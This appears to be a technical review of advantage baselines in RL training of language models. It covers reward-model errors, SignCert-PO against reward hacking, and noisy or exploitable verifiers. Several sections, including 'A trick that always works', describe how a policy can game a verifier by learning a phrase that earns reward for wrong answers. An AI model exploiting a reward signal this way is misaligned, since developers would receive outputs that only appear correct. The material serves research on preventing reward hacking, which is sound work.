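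Shang and colleagues tested this idea on language models by comparing partial credit with all-or-nothing rewards. They added the same two formatting constraints to every prompt, such as starting the response with a verb, and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on groups of 96 outputs. Partial credit gave a reward of 0.5 for each satisfied constraint, while the all-or-nothing scheme gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. When the starting model satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, the policy could learn only the easier one under partial credit. With all-or-nothing rewards, it could learn both, but did so in only about half of the runs. In the rest, it learned neither, presumably because it too rarely produced an output that satisfied both.

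When the two constraints were about equally likely to be satisfied at the start, both schemes tended to work. Results with a Llama and an OLMo model were similar. But for some pairs with very unequal starting probabilities, partial credit taught both constraints quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so starting probabilities alone don't predict which scheme is better.

### Counting only the harmful mistakes

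Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of test examples in which the preferred answer scores higher than every rejected one. This counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware accuracy that also accepts an example if all the rejected answers score below the policy's mean for that prompt:

highest rejected score < max( preferred score, mean score ).

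They estimate the mean from ten sampled outputs. A weighted version gives less weight to examples whose answers the policy is unlikely to produce.

To test these measures, they trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters using RLOO. They trained each one using each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, on about 10,000 prompts. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward. For each language model, they then ranked the 13 reward models by accuracy and by how much training had raised ArmoRM's score, and compared the two rankings.

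Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the results better than plain accuracy, and choosing a reward model by it usually sacrificed less of the possible improvement. Weighting by probability didn't help consistently. But no measure's rank correlation with the improvement reached 0.4, and some correlations were negative. With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.29 by chance alone, so these results are weak evidence about any single language model. The advantage of harm-aware accuracy is more credible because it mostly recurred with another dataset, another stand-in for the true reward and a GPT model as judge. Accuracy measured on RewardBench2, a public benchmark, predicted the results much worse than accuracy measured on the training prompts.

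The harm-aware rule can also excuse harmful errors. When it excuses a wrong ranking, both answers score below the mean, so training suppresses both. This is harmful if the preferred answer was among the best the policy could give, but not if it was mediocre.

The theory covers policies with fixed features, exact gradients and a single prompt. A language model's features change during training, and its prompts share parameters, so an error on one prompt can affect answers to another. The experiments with language models show that the predicted effects can occur outside the theory's assumptions, but not how common those effects are.

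### When an advantage has the wrong sign

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look at individual samples instead of the average update. They assume that reward hacking often happens because an advantage has the wrong sign, so the update reinforces a bad output instead of suppressing it. These sign errors can't be checked directly during training because the true reward is unknown. Their method, SignCert-PO, computes how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign of an output's advantage, and gives the output less weight if a small change is enough.

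Most reward models compute a feature vector h for each output and turn it into a score with a final linear layer, s = w·h + constant. With the group mean as the baseline, the constant cancels and the advantage of output j is

Aⱼ = w · (hⱼ − h̄)

where h̄ is the average feature vector of the group. Changing the weights from w to w + δ changes the advantage by δ · (hⱼ − h̄). If δ has length at most ε, this change is at most ε‖hⱼ − h̄‖, and it reaches that size when δ points along hⱼ − h̄. The smallest change that can bring the advantage to zero therefore has length

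Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖.

Ono and colleagues call this the certified sign-preservation radius. The radius is small when an output scores close to the group mean, or when its features are far from the group's average but its advantage isn't correspondingly large.

To get the down-weighting rule, they replace each advantage with its worst case, assuming that the weights could be wrong by up to ε. A positive advantage becomes Aⱼ − ε‖hⱼ − h̄‖ and a negative one becomes Aⱼ + ε‖hⱼ − h̄‖. Both equal ρⱼAⱼ with

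ρⱼ = 1 − ε/Δⱼ.

An output with a radius of 2ε keeps half its advantage. If the radius is below ε, the weight on the advantage is negative and the update reverses direction. The trainer sets ε to a quantile of the radii in each batch, so at a quantile of 0.4 the method reverses the update for 40 percent of the outputs.

In the three-answer example, the group A, A, A, B has advantages of −0.025 for each A and +0.075 for B. Let d be the distance between the features of A and B. Each A is d/4 from the group's average and B is 3d/4 from it, so all four outputs have the same radius, 0.1/d. If A had a correct lead of 0.4, the radius would be 0.4/d. When ε lies between these two values, the method reverses the false update and keeps part of the correct one. GRPO's standardisation does nearly the opposite, because it enlarges the small false gap.

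But the radius measures how easily the reward model's result would change, not whether that result is correct. If the model overrated B by 0.9 instead of 0.5, B would lead by 0.5 and have a larger radius than the correct lead of 0.4. The method would then treat the false result as more reliable than the true one. Ono and colleagues' eight-action illustration works because they built it so that the two actions that exploit the reward model have unusual features, which get fairly low weight in the model's final layer. Those actions therefore have small radii despite their high scores.

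SignCert-PO is also not a baseline, because the amount it subtracts from each advantage depends on the sampled output's own features and score. The proof that baselines leave the expected gradient unchanged therefore doesn't apply. SignCert-PO does change the expected gradient, which it must do to correct for a biased reward model.

### Results on summaries and instructions

Ono and colleagues tested the method on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise, and AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. They used a larger "gold" model to label the preference data and trained a smaller reward model on those labels. After training the policy against the smaller model, they used the gold model to compare the policy's answers with reference answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the policy won.

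| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before policy-gradient training | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| UWO | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
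| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

UWO trains three reward models and penalises outputs on which they disagree. BSPO discourages outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, and AdvPO estimates the reward model's uncertainty from its features and training data. SignCert-PO needs only the reward model and takes about as long per step as Dr. GRPO.

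SignCert-PO came first in five of the six settings. The exception is TL;DR with Qwen2.5 1.5B, where BSPO beat it easily and Dr. GRPO beat it slightly. Of the five wins, only those with Pythia 1B and with Qwen2.5 1.5B on AlpacaFarm are clearly larger than the variation between runs. Several of the other methods' figures come from a single run.

With Pythia 1B on TL;DR, SignCert-PO's 39-point lead over Dr. GRPO depends largely on when training stopped. Dr. GRPO reached 55.8 percent partway through and then collapsed, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1 percent. Stopping each run at its peak would have reduced the lead to about 6 points. Avoiding the collapse is still useful, because in practice trainers can't observe the true reward to know when to stop. But SignCert-PO also relies on the KL penalty to avoid collapse, and both methods collapsed when the penalty was very weak.

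The quantile matters just as much. On the same task, SignCert-PO's win rate was 20.3 percent at a quantile of 0.1, no better than Dr. GRPO's, and 60.0 percent at 0.4. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, the win rate instead fell from 66.0 percent at 0.1 to 53.6 percent at 0.5. The researchers chose every method's settings using the gold model's judgments on the evaluation prompts, which a developer without a gold model could not do.

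Better reward models usually reduced the need for SignCert-PO. When the researchers trained Pythia 1B's reward model on 20 times as much preference data, the reward model overfit, and Dr. GRPO had a win rate of 64.1 percent, compared with at most 56.1 percent for SignCert-PO. With 10 times as much data, SignCert-PO's best setting had a win rate of 77.9 percent, compared with 55.3 percent for Dr. GRPO. These comparisons used one run per setting.

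Gemma-3-27B, a judge unrelated to the other models, ranked the methods in the same order on TL;DR with Pythia 1B, but it preferred SignCert-PO's summaries to the references only 43.7 percent of the time.

A simpler version of the method, which discounts outputs according to the size of their advantage and ignores the distance between features, had a 54.3 percent win rate with Pythia 1B. Most of the gain over Dr. GRPO's 21.0 percent therefore comes from discounting outputs that score close to the group mean. This makes sense when the reward model is poor, and over the Dr. GRPO run the small reward model agreed with the gold model on only 52.9 percent of pairs of the policy's outputs, where chance is 50 percent. During SignCert-PO training at the 0.4 quantile, agreement averaged 62.8 percent.

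### The sign depends on the baseline

Blaming reward hacking on flipped signs is a problem because the sign of an advantage depends on the baseline, while the expected gradient doesn't. In the three-answer example, no sign is flipped when the baseline is 0, which leaves every true reward and every score positive, or when it is 1, which makes them all negative after subtraction. A baseline of 0.5 flips the sign for B. The reward model's error and its effect on the expected update are the same in all three cases, so the number of flipped signs can't by itself measure the harm.

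Ono and colleagues argue that the sign of the advantage alone determines whether a single term of the update makes the output more or less likely. This is true, but the other terms can outweigh that term on average, as they did for A with the baseline of 0.85.

The choice of baseline also affects their method more than it affects ordinary policy gradients. For REINFORCE with a baseline that doesn't depend on the reward model, they derive a different radius, |s − b|/‖h‖. Changing b changes which outputs the method discounts or reverses, and therefore the expected update. Switching from a group mean to a fixed baseline would give a different correction for the same faulty reward model.

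The argument does hold when the reference is the policy's mean score. In a softmax policy with a separate logit for each answer, the expected update compares each answer's score with that mean, whatever baseline the trainer uses. If an error moves an answer's score from below the mean to above it, as with B, the expected update raises a logit it should have lowered. Dr. GRPO's group mean estimates the policy's mean, so Ono and colleagues examine roughly the right sign.

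Even then, the sign of an answer's advantage doesn't fully determine how the update affects it. A rising logit doesn't guarantee a rising probability, as with the best of the five outputs. When answers share features, B's logit can rise under the true rewards despite its negative advantage. A reward error can also weaken the push toward a good answer without changing the sign of its advantage, as overrating B does to A.

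The mean also depends on every score in the group. In the group A, A, A, B, the error on B flips all four signs, including those of the three A's, which the reward model scored correctly. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that a large error on one output can flip the signs of others. Their rule treats each output separately, so it can discount the three A's but doesn't identify B's score as the cause.

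### Where the two accounts disagree

In both accounts, the most damaging error is scoring a bad answer above the mean when it belongs below. Both also predict little harm when the reward model misranks two answers that belong below the mean but keeps them there, because their advantages stay negative and the policy moves away from both.

The two groups disagree about answers that are good but not outstanding. In the five-output experiment, the mediocre output's advantage falls from +0.8 to −0.1 when the reward model underrates it. Ono and colleagues would treat this change of sign as an error to guard against, but Shang and colleagues show that it speeds up learning, as long as the mediocre output doesn't resemble the best one too closely.

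In Shang and colleagues' analysis, an answer's effect on the update is proportional to how often the policy gives it, so the same error can be harmless at the start of training and serious later. The radius does not directly account for that frequency. It depends on the scores and features of the sampled outputs, so the method can respond to an exploit only once it appears in the samples.

Neither paper tests the other's prediction, and combining the two ideas could backfire. The underrated mediocre output is so common that it pulls the mean down close to its own score, so its advantage is only −0.1. The simplified version of SignCert-PO treats such small advantages as unreliable, and could reverse this one and return the policy to the mediocre output. Whether the full version would do the same depends on the reward model's features.

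## Group baselines with a verifier that makes mistakes

The reward models in the previous section could misjudge an output by any amount. A verifier returns only 1 or 0, so it can make only two kinds of mistake: accepting a wrong output (a false positive) or rejecting a correct one (a false negative). Neither is rare. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of mathematics training data in which over 38 percent of the responses that a rule-based checker had marked wrong were correct. It also cites tests in which language models acting as judges accepted 35 to 67 percent of wrong answers that opened with a promise to solve the problem step by step.

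A group baseline works fairly well when the verifier's mistakes are random across outputs, but it doesn't help when they are tied to something the policy can learn to write, such as that opening phrase.

### What random errors do to the advantages

Suppose 25 percent of the policy's outputs for a prompt are correct. The verifier accepts a wrong output with probability e₀ = 0.1 and rejects a correct one with probability e₁ = 0.2, whatever else the output contains.

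| | Clean verifier | Noisy verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of a correct output | 1 | 0.8 |
| Average score of a wrong output | 0 | 0.1 |
| Mean score | 0.25 | 0.275 |
| Average advantage of a correct output | +0.75 | +0.525 |
| Average advantage of a wrong output | −0.25 | −0.175 |

Both advantages shrink to 0.7 times their clean values. In general, an output with true reward r scores on average

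e₀ + (1 − e₀ − e₁) r,

the same relation that Shen and colleagues used for their contrastive rewards. Subtracting the group mean removes e₀ but leaves the factor 1 − e₀ − e₁. The expected gradient keeps its direction and loses 30 percent of its length. (The table uses the policy's mean score. A group mean that includes the output itself shrinks both columns by the usual (K−1)/K.)

The errors also add noise. Each accepted output gets an advantage of +0.725 and each rejected one −0.275, and 27 percent of the accepted outputs are wrong. No baseline can remove this noise. If ‖u‖² is about the same for all outputs, the trainer needs roughly 2.2 times as many samples to estimate the gradient's direction as well as it would with an error-free verifier.

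### Why standardisation does not restore the scale

GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't undo the shrinkage. It makes the update independent of the gap between two reward values, but random errors leave that gap at 1 and instead give some outputs the wrong score. In a large group, the standard deviation is 0.447 with the noisy verifier and 0.433 with the clean one, so GRPO divides by slightly more. The average standardised advantage is +1.18 instead of +1.73 for correct outputs and −0.39 instead of −0.58 for incorrect ones, so both are about 0.68 times their clean values.

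El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove the general result. If p is the share of correct outputs, the noisy verifier multiplies the standardised gradient by (1 − e₀ − e₁) times the ratio of the clean standard deviation to the noisy one. The variance of the noisy scores is

(1 − e₀ − e₁)² p(1−p) + p e₁(1−e₁) + (1−p) e₀(1−e₀).

In the example, these terms are 0.092, 0.040 and 0.068. Only the first reflects differences in correctness, and it makes up less than half of the total. Dividing by the square root of the first term would restore the clean scale exactly, but GRPO divides by the square root of the whole sum.

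The loss therefore depends on how hard the prompt is. The table keeps the same error rates and varies the share of correct outputs.

| Correct outputs | Accepted outputs that are wrong | Rejected outputs that are correct | Signal left, mean-centred | Signal left, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 86% | 0.5% | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| 25% | 27% | 7% | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 11% | 18% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
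| 98% | 0.3% | 92% | 0.70 | 0.24 |

Random verifier errors act like a smaller learning rate, the same for every prompt, if scores are not standardised. When scores are standardised, the errors weaken the update most on prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves, where most of the variation in scores comes from the verifier's mistakes.

### The threshold at J = 0

The factor 1 − e₀ − e₁ has a name in statistics, Youden's index or J. It equals the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, here 0.8 − 0.1. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether verifier noise only slows learning or can change its outcome. They model a policy that gives either a good or a bad answer and train it with GRPO in very small steps. If q is the probability of the bad answer, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the noisy scores, then

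dq/dt = −η (J/σ) q²(1−q)².

The right side is −J times positive factors, so its sign is the opposite of J's. If J is positive, the probability of the bad answer falls to zero. If J is zero, the policy doesn't change on average, and if J is negative, the probability of the bad answer rises to one. A verifier that accepts half of all wrong outputs can therefore still improve the policy, as long as it accepts more than half of the correct ones.

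Rad and colleagues tested the threshold on Python programming. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 problems, using groups of eight and no KL penalty, and randomly flipped the unit test results. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. The table gives the share of 594 validation problems that the model solved on the first attempt. Before training, it solved about 12.8 percent.

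| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicts the direction of change in every row. However, the two rows with J = 0.3 differ, even though the verifier is equally informative by this measure. Standardisation may explain the difference, because most outputs are wrong and frequent false positives therefore raise the standard deviation much more than frequent false negatives do. For a prompt with the starting success rate of 12.8 percent, the equation predicts that learning begins more than twice as fast with false negatives alone as with false positives alone. The observed gains were 3.2 and 1.8 points, respectively. The fit is only rough, since the same calculation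 predicts about the same initial speed for the J = 0.7 run as for the better J = 0.3 run, but the J = 0.7 run gained 5.8 points.

In the paper's equation, any positive J leads to the same final accuracy, and a smaller J only slows the approach. The paper calls this "rate, not fate." The actual training runs were still far apart after 1,410 steps, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about where the curves would end.

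The slowdown can also be worse than a constant factor. In the equation, q falls like 1/t² late in training with a clean verifier, but only like 1/t with any false negatives. Cutting the remaining errors tenfold then multiplies the training time by ten instead of about three. This matches the bottom row of the difficulty table, where standardisation left only 24 percent of the signal. If the trainer subtracts the mean without standardising, q falls like 1/t in both cases, and J only scales the speed.

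El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise lowers the accuracy to which training converges, which seems to be the opposite conclusion. The results differ because of the KL penalty. Without a penalty, even a weak push towards correct outputs eventually gets the policy there. With a fixed penalty, training stops where the push and the penalty balance, so a weaker push leads to a lower final accuracy. In their formula, a starting accuracy of 25 percent and a penalty coefficient of 1 give a final accuracy of 81 percent with a clean verifier and 57 percent with the error rates used here. With a coefficient of 0.1, both final accuracies are very close to 100 percent. The equation in *Rate or Fate?* behaves the same way when it includes a KL penalty.

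### A trick that always works

Suppose a verifier's only error is that it accepts any wrong output containing a certain phrase. Of the policy's outputs, 25 percent are correct, 5 percent are wrong but contain the phrase, and 70 percent are wrong and don't contain it. The mean score is 0.30, so the correct outputs and the wrong outputs with the phrase both get an advantage of +0.70, while the other wrong outputs get −0.30.

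With any baseline b shared by the group, correct outputs and trick outputs both get 1 − b, which standardisation turns into 1.53. Since both kinds of output have the same score, no function of the group's scores can separate them.

This verifier has better average error rates than the random one. It accepts 0.05/0.75, or 6.7 percent, of wrong outputs and rejects no correct ones, so J is 0.93. But it always accepts the same wrong outputs. The trick gets +0.70 every time, whereas each wrong output in the random case averaged −0.175 over repeated samples.

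J doesn't stay at 0.93 either. As ordinary wrong outputs become rarer, the trick makes up a larger share of those that remain, so the false-positive rate rises towards 100 percent and J falls towards zero. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change during training, but in that case the initial J is a poor predictor of how training ends.

Their analysis also suggests that, among answers the verifier scores equally, the one that starts with the highest probability gradually displaces the rest. Correct solutions often come in many forms, and if ten forms share the 25 percent equally, each has a probability of 2.5 percent, half that of the trick. By their equation, the trick then eventually takes over. The calculation gives each form its own parameters. In a language model, correct solutions probably share features and reinforce one another, which would help them against the trick.

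The main theorems of El Mansouri and colleagues, Cai and colleagues and Rad and colleagues assume that, once the prompt and the output's correctness are fixed, the verifier's error is independent of everything else about the output, which rules out such tricks. The random flips in *Rate or Fate?* satisfy this assumption by construction. Cai and colleagues show that when the assumption fails, there remains a bias equal to the covariance between the verifier's verdict and the direction u among outputs of equal correctness. In the trick example, the verdict on wrong outputs varies with the phrase alone, so this covariance is generally not zero.

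### Correcting the rewards

If the trainer knows e₀ and e₁, a simple formula makes the scores right on average:

corrected reward = (score − e₀) / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, an accepted output gets a corrected reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. The corrected reward then averages 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones. This method comes from supervised learning with mislabelled data. Cai and colleagues call it the backward correction, and El Mansouri and colleagues use the same formula.

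Group baselines undo much of the correction. Subtracting the group mean cancels the − e₀, which leaves only a multiplication by 1/0.7, or 1.43. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels that too, so the correction has no effect in GRPO, as both papers point out. El Mansouri and colleagues estimate the variance of the true rewards by subtracting the part that the verifier's errors add, and divide by the square root of that estimate instead. Cai and colleagues skip the group standardisation and use a fixed or slowly changing scale.

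In Dr. GRPO, which doesn't standardise, the correction only increases the multiplier on the reward part of the update. El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of error rates for all prompts, so the multiplier was the same everywhere. Constant factors have little effect on the updates of an optimiser such as Adam, so the correction mainly changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. Cutting the penalty's coefficient by 30 percent should have nearly the same effect.

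They tested it with random flips at the rates used here. The table gives accuracy in percent after training with Dr. GRPO, on grade-school problems (GSM8K) or competition problems (MATH).

| Model and benchmark | Clean verifier | Noisy, uncorrected | Noisy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.33 | 69.40 | 71.17 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.69 | 59.84 | 71.04 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.93 | 39.70 | 43.32 |
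| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.76 | 51.01 | 51.70 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.24 | 39.49 | 45.16 |

The correction helped in every row. But the corrected Llama-3.2-1B beat the same model trained with a clean verifier by more than 5 points. The theory can't explain this, because the correction recovers the clean gradient only on average and with extra noise. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. Variation between runs is a simpler explanation, but the tables don't report it. The uncorrected Llama-3.2-3B also did better with much heavier noise (52.56 percent at rates of 0.3 and 0.4) than with the lighter noise in the table (51.01 percent).

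A more realistic test replaced the flips with existing reward models, whose scores were converted to 0 or 1 with a threshold. Their error rates were estimated on a fifth of the data. One model accepted 21.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 32.4 percent of correct ones, while another accepted 2 percent of wrong answers and rejected 39 percent of correct ones. On GSM8K, correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points with Dr. GRPO. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53 percent of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

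The GRPO results give a rough idea of how much chance affects the scores. With the first reward model, Qwen3-0.6B reached 76.47 percent without correction, 72.82 with the simple formula, and 79.12 with both the simple formula and the new divisor. By the paper's own argument, the first two use the same update, yet they differ by 3.65 points, more than the 2.65 that the full method gained. Because the simple correction cancels exactly, it can't have caused the lower score, although El Mansouri and colleagues read that score as evidence that correcting the rewards alone does harm.

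The estimated rates may also be inaccurate. The researchers created the wrong answers used in the estimate by altering numbers in correct solutions and adding bugs to working code. A reward model may be better or worse at catching these edits than at catching the policy's own mistakes, especially mistakes that training has favoured because the reward model misses them.

### A correction that is itself a baseline

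Cai and colleagues' second method, the forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate, e₁. It gives accepted outputs the weight e₁ and rejected outputs the weight e₁ − 1, which are +0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The average weight is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for correct outputs and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for wrong ones, so the policy learns only by moving away from wrong outputs.

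Both weights equal the score minus 0.8, so the forward correction is an ordinary baseline with the fixed value 1 − e₁. By the identity in the first section, its expected gradient is the same as with no correction. The gap between correct and wrong outputs is 0.7, as with the group mean. Any other constant would also get the direction right, so knowing e₁ isn't necessary for that. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and argue that the baseline matters because of finite batches, clipping and the KL penalty.

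In practice, the forward correction differs from a group mean. Its baseline of 0.8 is far above the mean score of 0.275, so most updates are negative, a setting that Chung and colleagues called non-committal. If ‖u‖² is constant, its updates are about 2.4 times as noisy as those with the mean score as the baseline. It also produces updates from groups in which every output gets the same verdict. When the verifier rejects every output, the group mean gives zero advantages, while the forward correction pushes each output down with a weight of −0.8.

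Cai and colleagues trained four models on mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks. With rewards randomly flipped at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, both corrections came close to the results with clean rewards. When the researchers used wrong error rates, the forward correction's results hardly changed, as expected of a baseline. The backward correction did worse when they overestimated the rates, because its formula then divides by too small a number.

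To test with real errors, they used a rule-based checker and had a small language model re-examine a sample of the outputs the checker rejected. In the "appeals" condition, outputs that passed the second check received the reward. The forward correction used the same second checks to estimate e₁. The table gives average accuracy in percent over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Appeals | Appeals with forward correction |
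|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points for every model. Appeals alone did worse than the plain checker for three of the four models, although they were meant to repair its false negatives. Perhaps the second model also accepted wrong answers. The judge did worse than the plain checker every time, and Llama scored lower after training on the judge's verdicts than it had before training.

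It is less clear that the error model explains the improvement. The corrected runs omit group standardisation, which ordinary GRPO includes, so the comparison changes two things at once. Cai and colleagues also made the false-negative rate depend on the format of the answer, 0.05 for some formats and 0.45 for others, with a false-positive rate of 0.2. Even in the worse formats J is 0.35, so by the threshold theory uncorrected training should still have improved the model. Instead, it lowered average accuracy from 20.3 to 17.6 percent, while the corrected runs reached 31.2 and 31.9 percent. Neither correction changes the direction of the expected gradient, so a gap this large must come from something else in the update. A run with Dr. GRPO on the same noisy rewards would help separate the explanations.

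That test violated the independence assumption only mildly. The flips depended on a hash of the output's text, so the same output always got the same verdict, but the wrong outputs marked correct had no common feature for the policy to learn.

### Errors that hit one output or the whole group

How errors are spread within a group matters as much as how frequent they are. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, using groups of 16 outputs. They flipped test results at random in four patterns, each at a rate of 10 percent. The table gives the best average test score on 90 validation problems.

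| What each error flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean verifier) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one output | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| A single test result for one output | 0.854 | 0.875 |

In both models, errors that affected outputs separately did more damage than errors shared by the group, though most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs.

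The results for the whole-group pattern are the main support for the claim in the paper's title. Late in training, Qwen3 8B stayed within 1 point of the clean result at error rates up to 20 percent and within about 2 points at 30 percent. At 20 percent, the confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The best score dropped to 0.817 at 40 percent and 0.599 at 50 percent. Plesner and colleagues don't claim a general tolerance threshold. The errors in the worked example affect each output independently, which is the more harmful pattern.

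When the verifier flips a whole group, every reward r becomes 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. At an error rate of p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the clean one, so at 10 percent the update keeps 80 percent of its signal, with or without standardisation. More importantly, a whole-group flip can't create differences between outputs that had equal scores. If all 16 outputs are correct, their scores are still equal after the flip, and the group contributes nothing to the update. If the verifier instead makes independent errors on each output at a rate of 10 percent, it rejects at least one output in 81 percent of these all-correct groups. The resulting advantages are pure noise, and they become more common as the policy improves.

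Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges correctly predicted more than 90 percent of the test passes in their policy's outputs, but the smaller one also mistook more failures for passes. They did one training run per judge, and the results don't show what the policy learned to exploit. One would expect this pattern from errors that depend on the output, which random flips can't reproduce.

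### Lone outputs and lucky guesses

A single mistake can carry a lot of weight in a standardised group. If the verifier accepts k of G outputs, each accepted output gets √((G−k)/k) and each rejected one −√(k/(G−k)). For a group of 16:

| Accepted outputs | Weight of each accepted output | Weight of each rejected output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
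| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

(Dividing by the sample standard deviation, as the code of Plesner and colleagues does, gives 3.75 instead of 3.87.)

A lone accepted output gets nearly four times the weight of an accepted output in an evenly split group. Subtracting only the group mean gives weights of 0.94 and 0.50, less than a factor of two apart. The extra weight makes sense if the lone output is a rare success on a hard prompt. But at the error rates above, on a prompt the policy solves 2 percent of the time, a lone accepted output is wrong 86 percent of the time.

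The same thing happens when the verifier checks final answers perfectly but accepts a correct one reached by faulty reasoning. A policy that can't solve a problem may still guess the answer, especially if the answer is a small whole number or one of four options. If the developers want sound reasoning, a lucky guess is a false positive, and on a hard prompt it is often the only accepted output in its group.

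The verifier also rewards lucky guesses consistently, because the right answer to a given problem never changes. If the answer is 7, each update on that problem makes the policy more likely to answer 7, whatever its reasoning. The effect of luck averages out only over many problems with different answers. Repeating a small set of problems for many epochs gives the policy more chances to memorise the answers.

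Subtracting the group mean without standardising reduces the extra weight on the lucky output, but that output still gets a positive advantage and the failed attempts still get negative ones. Distinguishing a lucky answer from a well-reasoned one takes information that the final answer doesn't contain, such as a check of the intermediate steps.

### When all outputs are equally correct

If every output in a group gets the same verdict, the advantages from the verifier's reward alone are all zero. Many training set-ups add a small second reward, such as one for brevity or correct formatting, and the differences within such a group then come only from that reward. Suppose four outputs are all correct and earn brevity bonuses of 0.010, 0.008, 0.005 and 0.001. Their standard deviation is 0.0034, so the standardised advantages are +1.18, +0.59, −0.29 and −1.47.

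In a group with two correct and two wrong outputs, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and the same bonuses have little effect. Standardisation therefore gives the bonus nearly 150 times as much influence when correctness doesn't vary. Wang's household agents failed for this reason. The effect isn't always harmful, since developers may want the policy to prefer shorter solutions among correct ones. When all the outputs are wrong, however, the same bonus teaches the policy to produce shorter wrong outputs.

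In the runs of Plesner and colleagues, outputs without a code block received a fixed penalty of −0.25, which the random errors did not affect. At an error rate of 50 percent for whole groups, the test results carry no information on average, but the penalty still does. Qwen3 8B still improved from 0.487 before training to a best score of 0.599, averaged over four runs that varied widely. The penalty probably explains much of this gain, because a program that the model fails to put in a code block can't pass any test.

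A trainer can drop the division, which worked for Wang, or compute the divisor from correctness alone and skip groups where the divisor is zero.

### Are group advantages biased even with a perfect verifier?

Some researchers describe group-relative advantages as biased even without verifier errors. This can be true even though the group mean provably only rescales the expected gradient, because the two claims concern averages over different groups.

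Take a prompt that the policy solves 5 percent of the time, a perfect verifier and groups of eight. Over all groups, the group mean averages 0.05, as it should. But 66 percent of the groups contain no correct output and contribute nothing to the update. The groups that do contribute have mixed outcomes, so each has at least one correct output and a mean of at least 0.125. If p is the success rate, the average of the mean over mixed groups is

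(p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1−p)^G),

which is 0.149 here, about three times the true success rate. For a prompt that the policy solves 95 percent of the time, it is 0.851 instead of 0.95.

In the groups that produce updates, the baseline is therefore too high on hard prompts and too low on easy ones. On a hard prompt, a correct output gets less credit than it would against the true mean, and a wrong output is pushed down more. The reverse happens on an easy prompt. The effect shrinks in larger groups; with 16 outputs, the average baseline for the hard prompt drops from 0.149 to 0.089.

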